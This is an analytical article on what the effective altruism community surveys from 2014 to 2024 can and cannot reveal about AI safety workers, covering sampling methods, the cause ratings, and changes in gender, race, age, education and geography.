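# Effective altruism community surveys as evidence on who works in AI safety

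## What the surveys measure and why they are used to describe AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, and to act on what they find. Its main causes are global poverty, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes, including those that advanced AI might cause. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Surveys of the EA movement became a source of information about the people who work in AI safety because many of them entered the field through EA groups, conferences and career advice, and because few researchers have tried to count or survey the field itself.

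The effective altruism movement has a visible recruitment route into AI safety. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the main survey of the movement, also provides administrative support to younger projects, several of which lead into AI safety. According to its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, one such project, Consultants for Impact, helped more than 50 consultants change jobs in 2025, with new employers ranging from a malaria charity to the UK's AI Security Institute. Another, the Global Challenges Project, ran workshops on AI and biosecurity risks for over 120 university students. Two more, Apollo Research and Truthful AI, do AI safety research. These examples do not show what share of safety researchers came through this route, which we would need to know before using a survey of the movement to describe the field.

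### The EA Survey

The EA Survey is a recurring online questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism. Each edition is named after the year people answered it, and some results come out a year later.

Two EA organisations, .impact and Charity Science, released the first survey in May 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, reports 2,408 visitors to the survey page. Of these, 1,146 answered a question on whether they could, "however loosely", be described as an effective altruist, and the 813 who said yes became the sample. .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* covers the second survey, which opened in November 2015. Other editions came out in 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024. The movement's online wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Survey*, still describes the survey as annual, which was roughly true until 2020.

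Accounts differ slightly on who ran the early surveys. The wiki entry credits the first to Rethink Charity, and *Please Take the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey!* (Tee, 2018) also names Rethink Charity as that year's organiser. Rethink Priorities now counts all the surveys since 2014 as the work of its own survey team. This is partly justified, because David Moss, who oversees the team, was one of the analysts of the first survey.

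Between the last two full editions, Rethink Priorities ran a supplement that was much shorter than the main survey. It opened the supplement in mid-December 2023 and planned to close it on 1 January 2024, according to its *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment*. The results are easy to misdate because Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported them together with those of the 2022 edition. The ratings of causes in their report come from 2022, while a question on how to divide resources among causes comes from the supplement, so the two come from different samples taken about a year apart.

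Funding for the surveys comes from inside the movement. When Rethink Priorities appealed for donations towards the 2024 edition, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement, had already agreed to pay half. The fund had done the same for the supplement, reasoning that survey results are a public good and other beneficiaries should contribute. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the community and runs its main conferences, also helps. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) explains that CEA worked with the survey team to pre-fill some answers for people who had taken the 2022 survey and agreed to this. CEA also put up $1,000 for one randomly chosen respondent to give to charity.

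These organisations are also the survey's main audience, and they influence what it asks. In 2020 the team split "movement building" off from a broader category because one organisation wanted it listed separately. When asked in a forum discussion about questions the survey had never included, Moss replied that his team would add them if the organisations it works with wanted them. Rethink Priorities lists the project's aims as gathering data on the community, tracking its changes and informing its decisions. Describing the AI safety workforce is not among these aims, so anyone who uses the survey to do so has to rely on questions written for other purposes.

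Outsiders also have limited access to the answers. In 2020 the organisers began sharing all responses with CEA, including names and email addresses, unless a respondent opted out. The invitation, *Please take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020), also announced that Rethink Priorities would not release an anonymised dataset that year. Anyone who wants an unpublished breakdown, such as the ages of people who work on AI, has to ask the team for it. Sleegers and Moss encourage such requests from the movement's decision-makers, and Moss wrote that the team can often answer within a day.

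### Who gets asked, and who counts

Nobody has a list of effective altruists, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. Hurford and colleagues explain in the first report that a pollster knows where Americans live and how to reach a random selection of them, but can identify effective altruists only by asking. The team therefore advertises the survey where it expects to find effective altruists and takes whoever answers. Statisticians call this an opt-in sample, meaning that people choose whether to take part and their chance of being selected is unknown.

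The survey is advertised through the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), the EA Newsletter, social media, local groups and partner organisations. People who want to share the survey can use a separate link. Rethink Priorities checks how much the results depend on the referrer, which is the link or channel through which a respondent arrived.

In 2024, Sleegers and Moss invited anyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism or is "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely". The message sent with the newsletter in 2022, which Moss quoted in the discussion under *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022), encouraged people to respond even if they were very new to EA. Respondents do not have to pass a membership test or have a job in any of the movement's causes. The 2024 edition drew 2,078 people. It is uncertain what share of the community they represent, although the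 team expects the most involved people to be the most likely to answer.

### The cause rating and the engagement scale

Two questions do most of the work when people use the survey to talk about AI safety.

The first is the cause rating, in which respondents rate each cause on a list, including reducing risks from AI, from 1 to 5. A 1 means "I do not think any resources should be devoted to this cause". A 2 means the cause is not a priority "but should receive some resources", and a 3 means it "deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities". A 4 means it is "a near-top priority", and a 5 means it is "the top priority".

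The team has used this scale since 2015. The 2014 survey only let people tick the causes they supported, so its figures are not comparable with later ones. Despite the wording of the highest rating, respondents can give a 5 to more than one cause, and some evidently do, since the shares who gave a 5 to just five of the listed causes in 2024 added up to 106%. More importantly, the question is about where resources should go, not what work the respondent does, so a retired teacher and the head of a safety laboratory can both answer 5 for AI.

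The second question dates from 2019 and asks people how involved they are in effective altruism. Its wording is longer because each level comes with examples. The table condenses the descriptions in Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 engagement levels* and *EAS2019 how many people are there in the EA community*.

| Level | Label | Involvement with EA | Use of EA principles in career or donation decisions |
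|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No engagement | Has heard of EA but does not engage with its content or ideas | None mentioned |
| 2 | Mild | Some contact, such as reading the book *Doing Good Better* or spending about five hours on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | None mentioned |
| 3 | Moderate | Several articles, podcasts or events, such as regular meetings of a local group | Sometimes considers them |
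| 4 | Considerable | Extensive contact, such as attending an EA Global conference, applying for career coaching or organising a meetup | Often considers them |
| 5 | High | Heavy involvement, perhaps leading a group or working at an EA-aligned organisation | Makes heavy use of them |

Reports on the survey usually combine levels 4 and 5 as "high engagement", although "High" is also the label for level 5 alone. From here on, "high engagement" means both levels.

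A job at an EA-aligned organisation helps define level 5 on the engagement scale, so a researcher at a safety non-profit with roots in the movement falls into that level almost automatically. A researcher with the same skills and daily work at a large technology company might choose 2, or never see the survey. When highly engaged respondents care more about AI, part of the reason may be that the scale sorts people by employer.

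### Four groups that overlap

CEA also collects data on gender, race, age, career stage and the year people first got involved when they register for its conferences. These records cover people who applied, were accepted and attended, whereas anyone with the link can answer the EA Survey.

Between them, the two sources get quoted as evidence about four different sets of people.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Which source observes it |
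|---|---|---|
| The EA community | People who identify with effective altruism or take part in it | The EA Survey, through an opt-in sample; CEA's records, for conference-goers only |
| AI-prioritising respondents | Survey respondents who rate AI risk 4 or 5, whatever their job | The EA Survey, through the cause rating |
| EA community members who work on AI risk | Researchers, but also policy, operations and fundraising staff | The EA Survey, if it asks about people's work and the team reports the answers by cause |
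| Safety researchers | People whose work is research on making AI safe, inside the movement or outside it | Neither source; surveys that recruit researchers directly reach some of them |

Prioritising AI risk, working on it and researching it are different things. A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and thinks AI is the world's most pressing problem is an AI-prioritising respondent, but she doesn't work in AI safety. An accountant at a safety institute who goes to EA meetups works on AI risk but does no research. An engineer who makes a company's models harder to misuse is a safety researcher, but the EA Survey will miss him if he has never heard of effective altruism.

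Far more respondents prioritise AI risk than work on it full-time. Roughly 70% of respondents in 2024 rated AI risk a near-top or top priority. In the same survey, only 28.7% named full-time work on an impactful cause as their main approach to doing good, and that figure covers every cause. Even if all of those people worked on AI, most respondents who prioritise AI would not be full-time AI safety staff. The survey's question about career strategy does not identify AI safety workers either, because it sorts people by kind of work, such as research or government and policy, rather than by cause.

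People who work at EA organisations differ from other survey respondents on at least one measure. Moss reported from the 2024 data that 36.9% of them are women or non-binary, against 29.1% of other respondents, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). EA organisations are not necessarily AI safety organisations, and the gap could be reversed among safety researchers. But a difference of about eight percentage points within a single survey suggests that the average for the whole community is an unreliable guide to any particular workplace.

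An alternative is to survey AI safety researchers directly. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes two questionnaires, one for the EA community and one for alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Surveying researchers targets the right population, but the results still depend on who hears about the survey and replies. The organisers acknowledged that their EA sample consisted almost entirely of highly engaged people, a much narrower group than the EA Survey aims to reach.

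### The latest published survey

The 2024 EA Survey is the most recent with published results. It opened on 9 December 2024, and the team planned to close it at the end of that month but might extend it. Rethink Priorities released the findings in instalments, starting with demographics in February 2025. Reports on how people get involved and what helps them have an impact came out that spring, followed by geography in August and community satisfaction in October. The results on causes, including AI risk, appeared on 4 December 2025.

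During 2025 the team also planned an interim survey for later that year and another full edition for 2026. No results from either have come to light. Rethink Priorities did not mention an interim survey in its November 2025 review of the team's work, but that review was selective because most of the team's projects are private commissions. In June 2026 the report on causes was still the latest EA Survey entry in Moss's list of posts. Rethink Wellbeing, a different organisation, sought EA respondents for a questionnaire on mental health and productivity to help plan programmes for 2026, but this is not an edition of the EA Survey.

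The newest figures therefore describe people who answered around December 2024. The two-year gap may not matter much for traits that change slowly, such as the movement's gender balance, but opinions about AI and the number of people employed to work on its risks could have changed a great deal.

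## Gender, race, age and education of EA Survey respondents, 2014 to 2024

In every edition of the EA Survey with published figures, most respondents were men, most were White, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Their average age rose by five years between 2014 and 2024. The share of men fell by seven percentage points, and all of that decline happened by 2018. The White share has fallen since 2017, but the size of the drop depends on how analysts count people who select more than one racial category.

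When the survey team published the 2024 results, it also recalculated the gender, race and age figures for earlier editions. The percentages and ages in the table come from that series. "Sample" is the number of respondents the organisers reported at the time of each survey, and "gave gender" is the number of answers used to calculate the gender percentages.

| Survey | Sample | Gave gender | Men | Women | White | Mean age | Median age |
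|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | no figure | 27.4 | 25 |
| 2015 | 2,352 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | not asked | 28.4 | 26 |
| 2017 | about 1,800 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2018 | 2,607 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% | 31.0 | 28 |
| 2019 | 2,513 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% | 30.7 | 28 |
| 2020 | 2,166 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 29.7 | 27 |
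| 2022 | 3,567 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 30.6 | 29 |
| 2024 | 2,078 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% | 32.4 | 31 |

In most years, fewer people gave a gender than were counted as respondents, presumably because some skipped questions or gave up halfway. In 2014 and 2018, the number who gave a gender is higher than the number of respondents, and the reason seems to be that the recalculated series includes some people the original analysts left out. They kept only people who called themselves effective altruists. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, for example, covers 2,607 of the 3,537 people who took part. The difference hardly affects the gender figures. Hurford and colleagues originally put men at 75.0% of the 2014 respondents who gave a gender, less than a point below the recalculated figure.

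### Which changes exceed the confidence intervals

The gender and race figures come with 95% confidence intervals, which account for random sampling error. If the intervals for two years don't overlap, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the intervals are calculated as if respondents were a random sample, and respondents chose to answer. Even when the intervals are far apart, the difference could still come from a change in the kinds of people who answered.

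The share of men among respondents fell between 2014 and 2024, and the confidence intervals for the two years (73.1% to 78.8% and 66.7% to 70.9%) do not overlap. Since 2018 the share has fluctuated between 66% and 71% with no clear trend. The only consecutive surveys in that period whose intervals do not overlap are those of 2020 and 2022, when the share dropped from 70.5% to 66.2%. More than half of that drop had been reversed by 2024.

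Part of the early fall in the share of men may have come from how the organisers found respondents. In 2014, 288 of the 813 respondents came through LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. Among those LessWrong respondents who gave a gender, 84.5% were men, compared with 70.1% among people the organisers contacted personally. A survey that relied less on LessWrong would have found a smaller share of men even if the community had not changed.

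The share of respondents who were women fell from 29.3% in 2022 to 26.3% in 2024. The intervals around these figures overlap slightly (27.6% to 31.0% and 24.2% to 28.4%), but that can happen even when a difference is statistically significant. A standard test of two proportions on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would be moderate evidence of a real decline if the samples were random. The number of respondents also fell sharply, by 47% among women and 39% among men, and the percentages don't show why it fell faster among women.

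Men's share of respondents fell by seven percentage points between 2014 and 2024, while women's share rose by just under four. The rest of the change came from people who chose neither answer, whose share rose from 1.6% to 4.9%. In 2024, 4% of all respondents were non-binary and 0.9% preferred to describe their gender themselves.

Rethink Priorities gives no confidence intervals for age, but the upward trend is clear, with the median rising from 25 to 31 in ten years. It would have risen by ten years if nobody had joined or left, so younger newcomers must have held it down. *EA Survey 2020* gives much the same explanation. In that year newcomers more than offset the ageing of existing respondents, and the mean age fell by a year. Between 2022 and 2024 they made almost no difference. The mean rose by 1.8 years and the median by two, about what would happen if the same people had answered both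 surveys.

Most EA Survey respondents are young. The *EA Survey 2017 Series* reports that 81% of those who gave their age were between 20 and 35. In 2020, around 80% of respondents were under 35, and the numbers dropped steeply from about that age. People over 34 made up a smaller share of the 2020 respondents than women did.

### How the coding of race changes the figures

The White column needs the most care. Most of the drop in the original reports, from 87% White in 2019 to 76% in 2020, comes from a change in what the analysts counted.

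The share of respondents who ticked White fell by around four percentage points between 2019 and 2020, from 86.9% to about 83%. Respondents could tick more than one race or ethnicity, and both of these figures include people who also ticked another. Rethink Charity reported the 2019 figure this way, but Rethink Priorities' summary for 2020 gave the share who ticked only White, which was 75.9%. This change in counting accounts for about seven of the 11 points between the two published figures.

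The survey team later broke the 2019 answers down further in a forum discussion:

- 80.5% ticked only White.
- 6.4% ticked White and something else.
- 13.1% did not tick White.

The recalculated series uses the first of these figures. The same answers can therefore accurately be reported as "87% White", "80% White" or "13% non-White". Among respondents who selected White and another category, the most common combination was White and Hispanic. The survey team didn't ask these respondents to choose one identity, so it is unknown whether they would call themselves White, mixed or something else.

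The size of the middle group, respondents who picked White and another option, is slightly uncertain. Dullaghan's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, published by Rethink Charity, reports that fewer than 5% of respondents picked more than one option, which is inconsistent with 6.4% picking White and another. Part of the gap may be because the two percentages were calculated from different sets of respondents.

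The recalculated figure for 2020 is harder to explain. The series has 81.5%, but the team's 2019 rule would have given 75.9%, and there is no published explanation for the difference. The team may have left people who ticked White and another box out of the calculation altogether. About 17% of respondents did not tick White, and dividing 75.9 by the sum of 75.9 and 17 gives 81.7%, almost the published figure. The counts also fit this explanation. The series has 1,278 White respondents out of 1,569 for 2020. If those 1,278 were 75.9% of everyone who answered, roughly 115 people are missing from the total, close to the number who would have ticked White and something else.

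If this is right, the 2020 entry isn't comparable with the 2019 one, and the gradual decline in the table is partly an artifact of how responses were coded. Under the "only White" rule, the share would have fallen from 80.5% in 2019 to 75.9% in 2020, and most of the decline up to 2024 would have happened in that one year.

The next table sets the original figures beside the recalculated ones.

| Survey | Originally reported as White | What the original figure counted | Recalculated series |
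|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88.9% | Ticked White, among 1,069 people who answered | 88.5% |
| 2018 | 78.3% | Ticked White, apparently among everyone, including people who gave no answer | 83.4% |
| 2019 | 86.9% | Ticked White, alone or with something else | 80.5% |
| 2020 | 75.9% | Ticked only White (about 83% ticked it at all) | 81.5% |
| 2022 | 76.3% | Not stated | 78.0% |
| 2024 | 75.0% | White, with a separate category for two or more identities | 75.0% |

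The share of White respondents fell from 89% in 2017 to 78% in 2018 without any marked rise in other groups, which the original report attributed to the many people who preferred not to answer. The six categories it lists add up to only 90%, so people with no recorded race were evidently still in the base, which lowered the White share. Rethink Charity's report a year later appears to have swapped the two years, giving 78% for 2017 and 89% for 2018, which reverses the trend.

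The gap is smaller for 2022. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reported that 76.26% of respondents were White. The later series has 2,464 White respondents, who would be 76.26% of about 3,230 people. That total is some 70 more than the series now uses, so the most likely reason for the gap is again that the percentages were calculated from different totals. Sleegers and Moss also corrected an error in their race charts after publication.

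Gertsch and Barnett (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reported that 621 respondents "preferred not to answer" the question on race, but 554 of them had filled in a short "Donations Only" form that had no question on race. McGeoch and Hurford, in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, describe this form as meant for people who had taken the survey before. The other 67 skipped the question, probably because it came at the bottom of the seventh page and they had already given up on the survey. A member of the survey team explained the figure in the discussion under the report, where some readers had wondered whether people were refusing to answer in protest.

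Another 120 people were hard to classify because the question asked for a separate yes or no for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, and they said yes to one without saying no to the others. The question also had no option for other groups, so Native American or Middle Eastern respondents could only decline all four, which would have made them hard to tell apart from people who hadn't answered. Leaving such respondents out raises the White share.

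The short form probably lowered the White share reported for 2017, because it removed experienced members from the race question, and later surveys found that people who joined earlier are more often White. A full count might well have exceeded 89%. The 2017 figure describes a sample tilted towards newcomers, and the gender figures probably do too, since only 1,160 people in the series have a gender recorded for that year.

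For these reasons, 2017 is a poor starting point for a trend, even though the fall in the White share the following year, from 88.5% to 83.4%, is the largest in the series and too large to fall within the confidence intervals. Comparing 2019 with 2024 is safer because the team appears to have counted people with several identities as "other than White" in both years. The White share fell from 80.5% (interval 78.9% to 82.2%) in 2019 to 75.0% (73.0% to 77.0%) in 2024.

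Sleegers and Moss explain that in 2022 they matched the survey's race and ethnicity categories to CEA's, which follow the British and American censuses, and that respondents from other countries may not think of race or ethnicity in those terms. In 2024, the largest group after White was Asian, at 10.3%, and 4.9% of respondents reported two or more identities.

### Newer cohorts, and two ways to explain them

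The survey team also sorts respondents into cohorts by the year they first got involved in effective altruism. In both 2022 and 2024, the more recent cohorts had more women and fewer White people than the older ones. The movement may have got better at recruiting women and people who aren't White, but the pattern would look the same if recruitment had never changed and these groups had been leaving faster than men and White people.

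Sleegers and Moss give an example in which 50 men and 50 women join in each of the years 2018, 2019 and 2020, and each cohort then loses ten women and five men a year. By 2020, the 2018 cohort would have 30 women and 40 men, or 43% women. The 2019 cohort would be 47% women and the 2020 cohort 50%. A chart of the three cohorts would show women's share rising steadily, even though 50 women and 50 men joined every year.

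Separating the two explanations requires following the same cohort from survey to survey. If women leave faster than men, people who joined in, say, 2016 should be more heavily male in the 2022 survey than in the 2018 one. Sleegers and Moss made this comparison and found no consistent or significant trend in that direction, though they warn that the earliest cohorts are small and therefore noisy. The method also can't distinguish people who have left the movement from those who have only stopped answering the survey.

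Respondents' stated plans point weakly the other way. In the part of *EA Survey 2022* on community satisfaction and retention, men rated their chance of staying involved slightly higher than everyone else did, averaging 5.48 against 5.26, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap might not be due to gender at all. The newest cohort was also less sure of staying than the older ones, and newer cohorts contain more women, so some of the gap could reflect how recently people joined. White respondents and all others gave almost identical ratings (5.41 and 5.43).

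If each new cohort included a larger share of women than the last, and men and women left at the same rate, the share of women in the whole sample should keep rising. It rose from 22.5% in 2014 to 29.8% in 2018, but has since fluctuated and ended lower, at 26.3%. Better recruitment alone can't easily explain why the rise didn't continue. Either women have left or stopped responding somewhat faster than men, or a change in how the survey reaches people has hidden the rise. The recruitment explanation fits race better, because the overall White share has fallen as newer, less White cohorts joined.

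Comparing the same cohorts across surveys adds little on race. Sleegers and Moss found no significant differences between surveys, except that respondents in 2017 were more often White than members of the same cohorts in later years. This would suggest that White members had been leaving faster, the opposite of the usual worry. More likely, the 2017 survey was unusual, since, as a footnote in the report points out, it would be strange for one group to leave much faster between 2017 and 2018 and never again. The same footnote says the 2017 survey had *fewer* White respondents than later ones, which contradicts the main text and is probably left over from before Sleegers and Moss corrected their charts.

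More than 90% of respondents in 2022 and 2024 either logged in or gave an email address, so the survey team can match individuals across the two surveys. It has done so for political views, in reply to a reader who suspected that left-wing members had quit. Roughly three quarters of the 2022 respondents did not reappear in the matched 2024 data, and left-wing respondents were no more likely to be missing than those in the centre. The same count by gender and race would be better evidence of who leaves than any comparison of cohort averages, although with so many people missing, it would still be hard to tell who had left the community and who had just not taken the survey again.

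Respondents to the 2024 survey had got involved in effective altruism at an average age of 26.7, with a median of 24. The average was about 25 in the earliest cohorts and about 28 in recent ones. The movement may now recruit older people, perhaps because ageing members introduce friends of their own age. Alternatively, people who join when older may be more likely to drift away, so that mostly younger recruits remain from the early years. Rethink Priorities thought the second explanation plausible in 2020, because the least engaged respondents were on average considerably older than the rest.

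### Students, universities and degrees

As respondents have got older, a smaller share of them are students. In 2014, 44% of those who answered the question were students (290 of 660), compared with 23.3% in 2024. The sharpest change since 2020 is among undergraduates, whose share fell from 17.7% to 9.4%, while the share in full-time work rose from 48.6% to 56.7%.

These 2020 figures are again higher than those in the original report, which had undergraduates at under 15% and full-time workers at 40.8%. Both figures are higher by a similar proportion in the later version, so the team probably excluded people who hadn't answered. Comparing the original 2020 figures with the 2024 results would exaggerate the rise in employment and understate the fall in undergraduates.

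Students made up 41% of people who got involved in the year before the 2022 survey, well above their share of the whole sample, so having fewer undergraduates in the sample does not necessarily mean that students have stopped joining. But they were still a minority of that year's newcomers, which is some evidence against the common idea that effective altruism recruits mainly through university groups.

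An unusually large share of respondents attended highly ranked universities. In 2024, respondents could list up to five universities, and 1,652 people named at least one. About 30% of them had attended a university in the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common at 4.7%, followed by Cambridge at 3.5% and Harvard at 2.4%. The team suggests that highly ranked universities are overrepresented partly because the movement's organisers have put more effort into outreach there. It also suggests that language plays a role, because highly ranked universities outside the English-speaking world have fewer respondents than expected from their rank.

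The large apparent rise since the 2022 report, in which Sleegers and Moss found only 18.4% from the top 25, is unlikely to be real. The 2024 percentage leaves out people who named no university. As a share of all 2,078 respondents it would be about 24%, which accounts for half of the difference. There is also something wrong with the 2022 figures, which put 38% of respondents in the top 100 and 61.3% outside the top 250, leaving less than 1% for the 150 universities in between.

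The figures for Oxford and Cambridge are more comparable across years. Together the two universities accounted for 7.7% of answers in 2019, when the question covered only undergraduate study, and 8.7% of respondents in 2020, when it covered any university. Their separate 2024 figures add up to about 8%. These results do not suggest that the sample has become much more elite.

In the 2019 survey, 20% of the 1,556 people who named an undergraduate university had attended one of the world's top 20. Men made up 74% of that group, slightly more than their share of the whole sample. Dullaghan thought the 20% was probably too low, since almost half of respondents had a postgraduate degree and might have earned it at a more prestigious university.

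In these reports, the team asked only in 2020 whether respondents were the first generation of their family to go to university. Overall, 17.2% were, compared with 11.5% of those living in the United States. Among American students in 2011–12, 33% had parents who hadn't been to college, and at Harvard the figure is around 15%. The comparison with students is rough, because people living in the United States may have studied elsewhere and first-generation students have become less common over time. But it suggests that respondents living in the United States come from educated families more often than Harvard students do.

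Degree levels are available only for 2018 and 2019. In 2018, 38% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 27% a master's and 13% a doctorate. In 2019 the figures were 42%, 30% and 16%, but the increase may not be real, because Rethink Charity counted people still working towards a degree that year. In total, 94% had a degree or were studying for one. Women were more likely than men to have reached master's level (33.5% against 29.4%) and less likely to have reached a doctorate (12.4% against 16.5%). Among respondents over 25, about half or more had completed a master's or doctorate.

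The team then dropped the question to make room for others, and the reports on 2022 and 2024 don't include degree levels either. The latest figure for how many effective altruists hold a PhD is therefore from 2019. Respondents are now older and fewer are undergraduates, so the share with a postgraduate degree may well have risen since then.

Computer science was the most common subject respondents had studied in 2017, 2018 and 2019, followed by mathematics. Gertsch and Barnett put them at 18.9% and 16.1% in 2017, well ahead of philosophy (9.9%), social sciences (8.6%), economics (8.4%), engineering (6.9%) and physics (6.7%). Respondents could choose several subjects, but the published shares add up to only about 95%, so they are probably shares of all the subjects chosen. If so, more than 18.9% of respondents had studied computer science. Economics and philosophy were one answer apart in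 2018, and by 2019 economics had replaced philosophy in third place. Of the respondents who had studied computer science, 45% had joined the movement since 2017.

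## Where respondents live and where they come from

Almost half of the people who answered the 2024 EA Survey live in the United States (34.4%) or the United Kingdom (13.5%). Another 32% live elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. After the US and the UK, the most common countries are Germany (7.0%), the Netherlands (5.8%), Canada (4.8%) and Australia (3.9%). Over two fifths of the rest-of-the-world group live in Canada or Australia. About 7% of all respondents live in low- and middle-income countries, roughly half of them in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

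The table shows how the figures have changed since 2018.

| Survey | USA and UK | Rest of Europe | Elsewhere | London | San Francisco Bay Area | New York | Washington DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 53% | no figure | no figure | 7% | 9% | 4% | no figure |
| 2019 | 55% | 24% | 21% | 7% | 9% | 5% | no figure |
| 2020 | 53% | no figure | no figure | 5.6% | 6.3% | 4.9% | no figure |
| 2022 | 49% | 32% | 19% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
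| 2024 | 48% | 32% | 20% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 3.8% |

The sample has slowly become less American and British, mostly because more respondents live in continental Europe. The change seems to have levelled off since 2022. Up to 2020, the five most common countries were always the US, the UK, Germany, Australia and Canada. Rethink Priorities reported that the share living outside these five countries rose from 22% in 2018 to 26% in 2019 and 31% in 2020, and the 2024 figures imply about 36%. The 2018 figure is a little uncertain, since Rethink Priorities originally gave it as 25%.

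London has had the most respondents of any city since 2022, when it overtook the Bay Area. The Bay Area's share dropped sharply between 2019 and 2020, but London's fell too, so some of the drop may be due to a change in who answered the survey. The survey team sees a long-term rise in Washington's share, perhaps because more people are doing policy work, although the share was the same in 2022 and 2024.

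London, the Bay Area, Washington and New York together account for less than 20% of the 2024 sample. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 40% of respondents lived in cities with fewer than ten other respondents. Few of these small places seem to be suburbs of the hubs. In 2018, the team checked 476 cities by hand and found only 45 within about 50 kilometres of another city on the list. Those 45 had 47 respondents in total, about 2% of the sample.

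### Country of origin

Until 2020, the survey asked where people lived but not where they came from. The team published a comparison of the two for 2022, although the summary of the 2024 results presents the comparison as new.

In 2024, 34.1% of respondents living in the UK came from another country, compared with 12.4% of those living in the US. The UK has far fewer respondents overall, but multiplying these percentages by each country's share of the sample shows that it has about as many respondents from abroad as the US (4.6% and 4.3% of the whole sample). Switzerland has the highest proportion of respondents from abroad, at 62%, and most of them came from Germany and France. Almost all respondents living in Poland came from Poland. In 2022, 1.8% of respondents came from India, but fewer than half of them still lived there. The US was the most common destination for those who had left.

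In the 2020 survey, between 85% and 91% of the earliest cohorts lived in the US or the UK, compared with half or fewer of those who had joined since 2017. The movement may have started in those two countries and spread, or early members from other places may have moved there later. Across the 2024 sample, a little under a fifth of the people living in the two countries had come from a different country. If the same were true of the earliest cohorts, about 70% of their members would be American or British by origin. The true figure could be lower because early members have had longer to move, but migration is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the cohorts.

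The origin figures do not show when or why people moved. Someone whose parents brought her to London at age four counts the same as someone who arrived last year to work at a safety institute.

### Ratings of AI risk by region

In 2024, respondents in the UK and the rest of Europe gave AI risk higher ratings than respondents in the US or the rest of the world. The ranking of causes was otherwise similar across regions, with AI risk and global health near the top, and climate change and mental health near the bottom.

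The team also calculated a broader score for each respondent, which gives some idea of how small these differences are. The score is the average rating of four longtermist causes (AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks) minus the average rating of two neartermist ones (global health and mental health). The UK's mean score was about 0.18 points higher than that of the US, and the standard deviation in each country was around one point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen UK respondent would score higher than a randomly chosen US respondent about 55% of the time. The score is a poor measure of views on AI, however. AI is one of four longtermist causes and mental health is one of two neartermist ones, so lowering the mental health rating by a point raises the score twice as much as raising the AI rating by a point.

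UK respondents cared more about AI risk than US respondents in 2024, but the order was the reverse in 2018. That year, Rethink Priorities found that 14.0% of UK respondents considered AI risk a top priority, compared with 20.3% in the US and 21.6% in Germany. The survey had several hundred respondents in both the UK and the US, so the gap between those two countries is probably too large to be chance.

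Ratings also differ within countries, so a US average combines cities with quite different views. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found that respondents in the Bay Area and Oxford rated AI risk significantly higher than those in Chicago.

Differences in engagement and age, rather than geography, may explain some of the gap between the UK and the US. In 2024, 41% of UK respondents were highly engaged (apparently meaning level 5 alone), compared with 24% of US respondents, and engaged respondents tend to rate AI risk higher. UK respondents were also about two and a half years younger on average.

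### Why the team stopped using US residence as a predictor

Multiple regression is the usual way to separate the effect of living somewhere from differences like these. It estimates how ratings vary with one trait while holding the other traits in the model constant. The team's models of the 2022 data included US residence as a yes-or-no variable. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, Elsey and Moss (2024) reported that US residence was associated with lower ratings for mental health and for "meta" causes, such as building the movement, and with slightly lower scores for longtermist causes.

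The team's first models for 2024 again showed differences between people inside and outside the US, this time in ratings of AI risk, climate change, mental health and other existential risks. But a yes-or-no variable for living in the US can mislead, because it compares the US with all other countries combined. Suppose the average rating for AI risk is 4.0 in the US and in the countries where nine tenths of the other respondents live, but 3.0 in the countries where the remaining tenth live. The average outside the US is then 3.9, so the model shows a US effect of 0.1 points, even though the US average is the same as the average in most other respondents' countries.

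To check for this, the team fitted a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, with a separate effect for each country, and compared the predicted ratings across countries. The effects varied widely, and the US did not stand apart from most other countries on any of the four causes. The apparent effect of US residence most likely came from a few outlying countries, such as the Philippines and India. The team therefore dropped US residence from the models it reported, because readers would have taken the result as a fact about Americans. Accuracy was not the reason for the change, since the random forest predicted ratings no better than the simpler regression.

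This is consistent with the regional averages, which are not adjusted for engagement or age. British and European respondents can rate AI risk higher on average even if nationality makes little difference after adjusting for those traits. However, it casts doubt on the US effects reported for 2022, because those models used the same yes-or-no variable and may have had the same problem.

### What can distort the counts

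The number of respondents in a city depends partly on how actively local organisers promote the survey, so the survey team warns against treating changes in a hub's share as growth or decline. The effect is probably strongest in small communities, where a group leader can persuade nearly every member to answer. In many countries, between 40% and 80% of respondents in 2024 belonged to a local group, compared with 25.8% in the UK and 21.9% in the US. London and the Bay Area also had low local group membership for their size. If reminders from local groups raise response rates, the survey will undercount people in the largest hubs relative to those in smaller places.

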